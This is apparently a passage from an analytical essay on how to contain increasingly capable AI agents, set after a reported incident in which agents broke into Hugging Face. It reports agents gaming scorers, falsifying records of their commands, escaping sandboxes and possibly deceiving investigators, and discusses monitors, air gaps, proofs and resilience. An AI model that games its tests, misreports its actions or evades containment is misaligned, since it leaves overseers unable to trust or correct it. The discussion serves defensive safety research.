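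In such cases, a monitor that accepts the model's written explanation that everything is simulated may let a real attack through. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A monitor could likewise flag the action regardless of the explanation, but it would then make less use of reasoning that helps distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones, and would probably raise more false alerts.

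## The dispute over whether defenses must grow with the threat

AI agents are getting better at escaping confinement, and their written reasoning is becoming less useful to the monitors that read it. Researchers, companies and security engineers disagree about how to respond. Some think any safeguard will eventually fail unless it improves along with the attacker. Others prefer safeguards that work equally well no matter how capable the attacker becomes.

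### Stronger sandboxes or different motives

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks developers who only secure their test environments are fighting a "losing battle". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes her warning that "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". She argues that if the agents' motives stay the same, they will search a stronger sandbox for holes as hard as they searched the old one.

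Cotra's evidence is the effort the agents put into cheating. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she says that the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours of setting up their message board, then spent five days on projects to fool the scorer. Some learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false entries. The false entries they found were small and fairly obvious, but a monitor that reads a falsified record could miss what the agent actually did.

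In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra predicted in late August that within six months leading agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", a hidden group of agents that keeps running on an AI company's computers without permission.

Cotra wants developers to change how they train models, because training had made the agents very persistent and many of them then received impossible tasks. She recommends removing training tasks that reward cheating instead of adding others that punish it, because a model trained on both may learn to avoid getting caught. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs and a monitor catches 80. If the developer discards those 80 and trains on the rest, the other 20 still earn rewards, all for methods the monitor misses. Cotra therefore advises developers to keep monitoring separate from rewards and to repair the faulty tasks.

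This approach is difficult because nobody can inspect a model's motives as directly as an engineer can inspect a network. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that no complete list exists of what a leading model might try next. It recommends limiting what the model is allowed to do and enforcing the limit from outside the model. Tests of motives are also becoming less reliable as models get better at recognizing them, so a developer who had removed a model's tendency to cheat might not be able to tell that it was gone.

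Cotra's forecast is most convincing for sandboxes made of complex software, where a better attacker will probably find more flaws. It is less convincing when the safeguard is the lack of a network connection. One reader of her essay asked why OpenAI hadn't just unplugged the machines. But Cotra does not reject isolation. She told the podcast that developers should harden their tests and improve their training, and that even doing both would not solve the problem.

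### Cutting the connection

Many security practitioners concluded from the same attack that developers need stricter isolation. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting company Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Alspach describes one possible design, running the models on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agreed that developers should consider this design.

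Both men work for companies that sell security services, but their argument is sound for attacks over a network, because an agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist, however skilled it is.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, also wants developers to build containment now, before a worse accident forces them to. She thinks the model did exactly what it was told, "through gaps nobody knew were there". Nobody knew about the flaws in OpenAI's package server, but staff had noticed a message board weeks before the attack. The agents also worked on fooling the scorer, which is hard to describe as following instructions.

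An air gap around a company does little about the danger that most concerns Cotra, which is inside the company. The company's internal network contains the largest supply of computing power and the systems that train new models. Agents that gained control of those systems could start more agents or tamper with the next model's training data without sending anything across the gap. Barriers within the company would help, but each one slows research, as weight enclaves do.

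Isolation also ends when the developer releases the model. If its motives haven't improved by then, the air gap has only delayed the problem. The delay still gives researchers time to study the model before it can reach anyone else's systems.

### AI models as defenders

OpenAI took a third position in its August 18 statement, saying it expects "models to soon drive most security work", including defense against other models. The company considers it crucial that monitoring, alignment and security measures all scale with the models' capability.

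The best argument for adaptive AI-driven defenses is that a company can't double its number of skilled security engineers every few months, but it can run twice as many copies of a model, and each new model can also be better at defense. Some work is already impossible without AI, and even the outside investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also slowed its progress, which gave its defenses time to catch up. According to its *Path to Astra*, it did not restart its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

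But the defending models may share the attackers' faults. Axios reports that the AI agents helping the investigators included one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe it deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that sabotage would be hard to recognize because these models make so many ordinary mistakes. An investigator who found a false statement would probably blame carelessness.

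Running more copies of the same model doesn't solve this, because they all have the same faults. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that independently developed models, including open ones, might be more likely to expose a conspiracy. Cotra doubted that open models could keep leading ones in check, because the open models would be much less capable.

Making a machine-learning system harder to fool often makes it less accurate, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The system has to ignore some patterns that are useful for prediction because attackers can manipulate them. An antivirus program hardened in this way may detect less new malware. So even if a defense grows more capable along with the attacker, it may not become equally reliable. CSET recommends offsetting such risks with several different systems, including some that don't use machine learning.

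### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Scholars had often described the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio, in which an attacker might need $3 million for every $1 million the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective.

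They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. Each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other, and a flaw is useless to the attacker if the defender has found it too. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) ÷ N.

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the defender has probably missed the attacker's flaw, so the attacker has on average 1 × 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. If each side finds five, that number rises to 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

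Their formula assumes that no new flaws appear. But AI makes it easier to write software as well as to search it for flaws, so the number of flaws may grow along with both sides' efforts. The table extends the example to this case, showing how many flaws only the attacker knows if the program starts with ten and gains a certain number for each unit of effort that both sides add.

| Effort on each side | No new flaws | Half a new flaw per unit | Two new flaws per unit |
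|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 26.9 |

If the program gains half a new flaw per unit of effort, the defender catches up at an effort of 19, later than if it gains none. If it gains two per unit, the defender never catches up, and at an effort of 50 it has missed 58 of the program's 108 flaws. The dividing line is one new flaw per unit of effort, below which the defender eventually finds every flaw.

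It isn't clear which column best describes real software. OpenAI's searches of Linux suggest that it has many old flaws, but the number could be finite. Developers can move their software toward the left of the table by writing new code in a memory-safe language.

The formula is too optimistic in treating a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, repairs lag behind discoveries, as they did with Linux. If both sides find all ten flaws in the example but the defender has fixed only five, the attacker can still use the other five.

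The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that a correlation would favor the defender, who would miss fewer of the flaws the attacker finds. They thought automated tools might increase the correlation. Having similar models on both sides therefore helps the defender search for flaws, although it weakens monitoring.

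More investment by both sides doesn't always favor the defender in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship defending itself with interceptor missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 90% of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles produce one hit on average, and 1,000 missiles produce 100, even though the ship has fired 100 times as many interceptors.

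If a conversation filter or monitor misses a fixed share of attacks, 100 times as many attempts will result in 100 times as many successful attacks, even if the developer runs the filter 100 times as often. A defender can eventually cover every part of a border or fix every flaw in a finite list, but attackers can write an unlimited number of new prompts. The defender therefore has to reduce the miss rate or limit what a successful attack can do.

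### Proofs and the physical world

Formal proofs offer defenders a way to stop competing with the attacker. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should run only on systems that provably meet their safety requirements. A valid proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible.

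Proofs also address the problem of shared faults. Because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, developers could let even an untrusted AI model write both the software and the proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
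- a verifier, which produces a proof or other checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Most objections concern the first two parts. A proof shows that a model of the system meets a written specification, and either can differ from the physical world. Even the seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as described.

Engineers might prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. They couldn't prove that a sequence missing from the list is safe, because nobody can model accurately enough what it would do inside a living body. Even if the proof is correct, an attacker could succeed by finding a harmful sequence that the list left out or a way to tamper with the machine.

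In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly object that formal guarantees often fall short in open-ended environments where people can't foresee every new risk. Supporters of these guarantees could answer that a proof is useful even if it covers only one component. For example, engineers could prove that the software enforcing a data-rate cap never lets through more bits than the cap allows.

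That answer is convincing for small digital parts with clear requirements, but much weaker for a claim such as "this AI system will not harm people", because nobody knows how to write that as a specification.

### Preparing for safeguards to fail

Every position so far is about how to prevent attacks from succeeding. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favor a broad portfolio of defenses, of which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central.

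Resilience is the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it, and much of it does not depend on predicting the attack. A hospital with tested backups and a way to treat patients without its computers can recover from many kinds of intrusion, whether by a person or an AI agent. Limiting what each system can reach also helps, because it leaves less damage to repair.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI capability. If they are right, there may be more time to prepare than forecasts of AI capability suggest. But building resilience also requires organizations to change, so it may be just as slow. Attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change, and OpenAI's agents needed only days to break into Hugging Face.

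Some failures also can't be reversed. A company can restore its files from a backup, but it can't recall a copied AI model or a released pathogen. Resilience is therefore more useful against frequent, limited harm than against rare catastrophes, which mostly have to be prevented. A broad portfolio allows for both resilience and prevention, but leaves open how much to spend on each.

### Developing safety and capability together

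Sun and colleagues, who work at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, propose that safety and capability should evolve together. They compare this to an immune system, which adapts through repeated exposure to disease. On a chart of safety against capability, they want AI development to stay close to the diagonal. It may fall below the line briefly, but not for long. Their process has three steps:

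1. Verify that the current system is within a defined safety margin.
2. Upgrade it, using simulated attacks and feedback to keep the new version within the margin.
3. Repeat the second step for each later upgrade.

Fast models would respond to threats immediately, while slower ones would reason about them more carefully. If the system shows unacceptable behavior or meets a risk outside its margin, developers halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a version they can verify.

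This plan is attractive because developers never have to trust a system far more capable than the last one they checked. It also gives them a reason to pause when safety falls behind, as OpenAI did in August.

Like a proof by induction, the plan works only if the first system is safe and every upgrade preserves that safety. Nobody has established either condition for leading models, which nobody can check completely. Sun and colleagues criticize formal guarantees but also depend on verification, and the highest of their five safety levels requires mathematical proof. Their comparison with immunity is also limited because, as they acknowledge, biological systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas a single catastrophic failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible.

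Training on simulated attacks also carries the risk Cotra describes. If each upgrade removes only the bad behavior the tests detect, any bad behavior left may be the kind they miss. Developers would need some tests they never use for training, and would have to replace those tests once the results began to influence how they built the next model.

The halt-and-rebuild step may be the easiest part to adopt, because developers can save verified versions and rehearse a shutdown without first working out how to measure safety. But someone has to notice the failure and the shutdown has to work, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.
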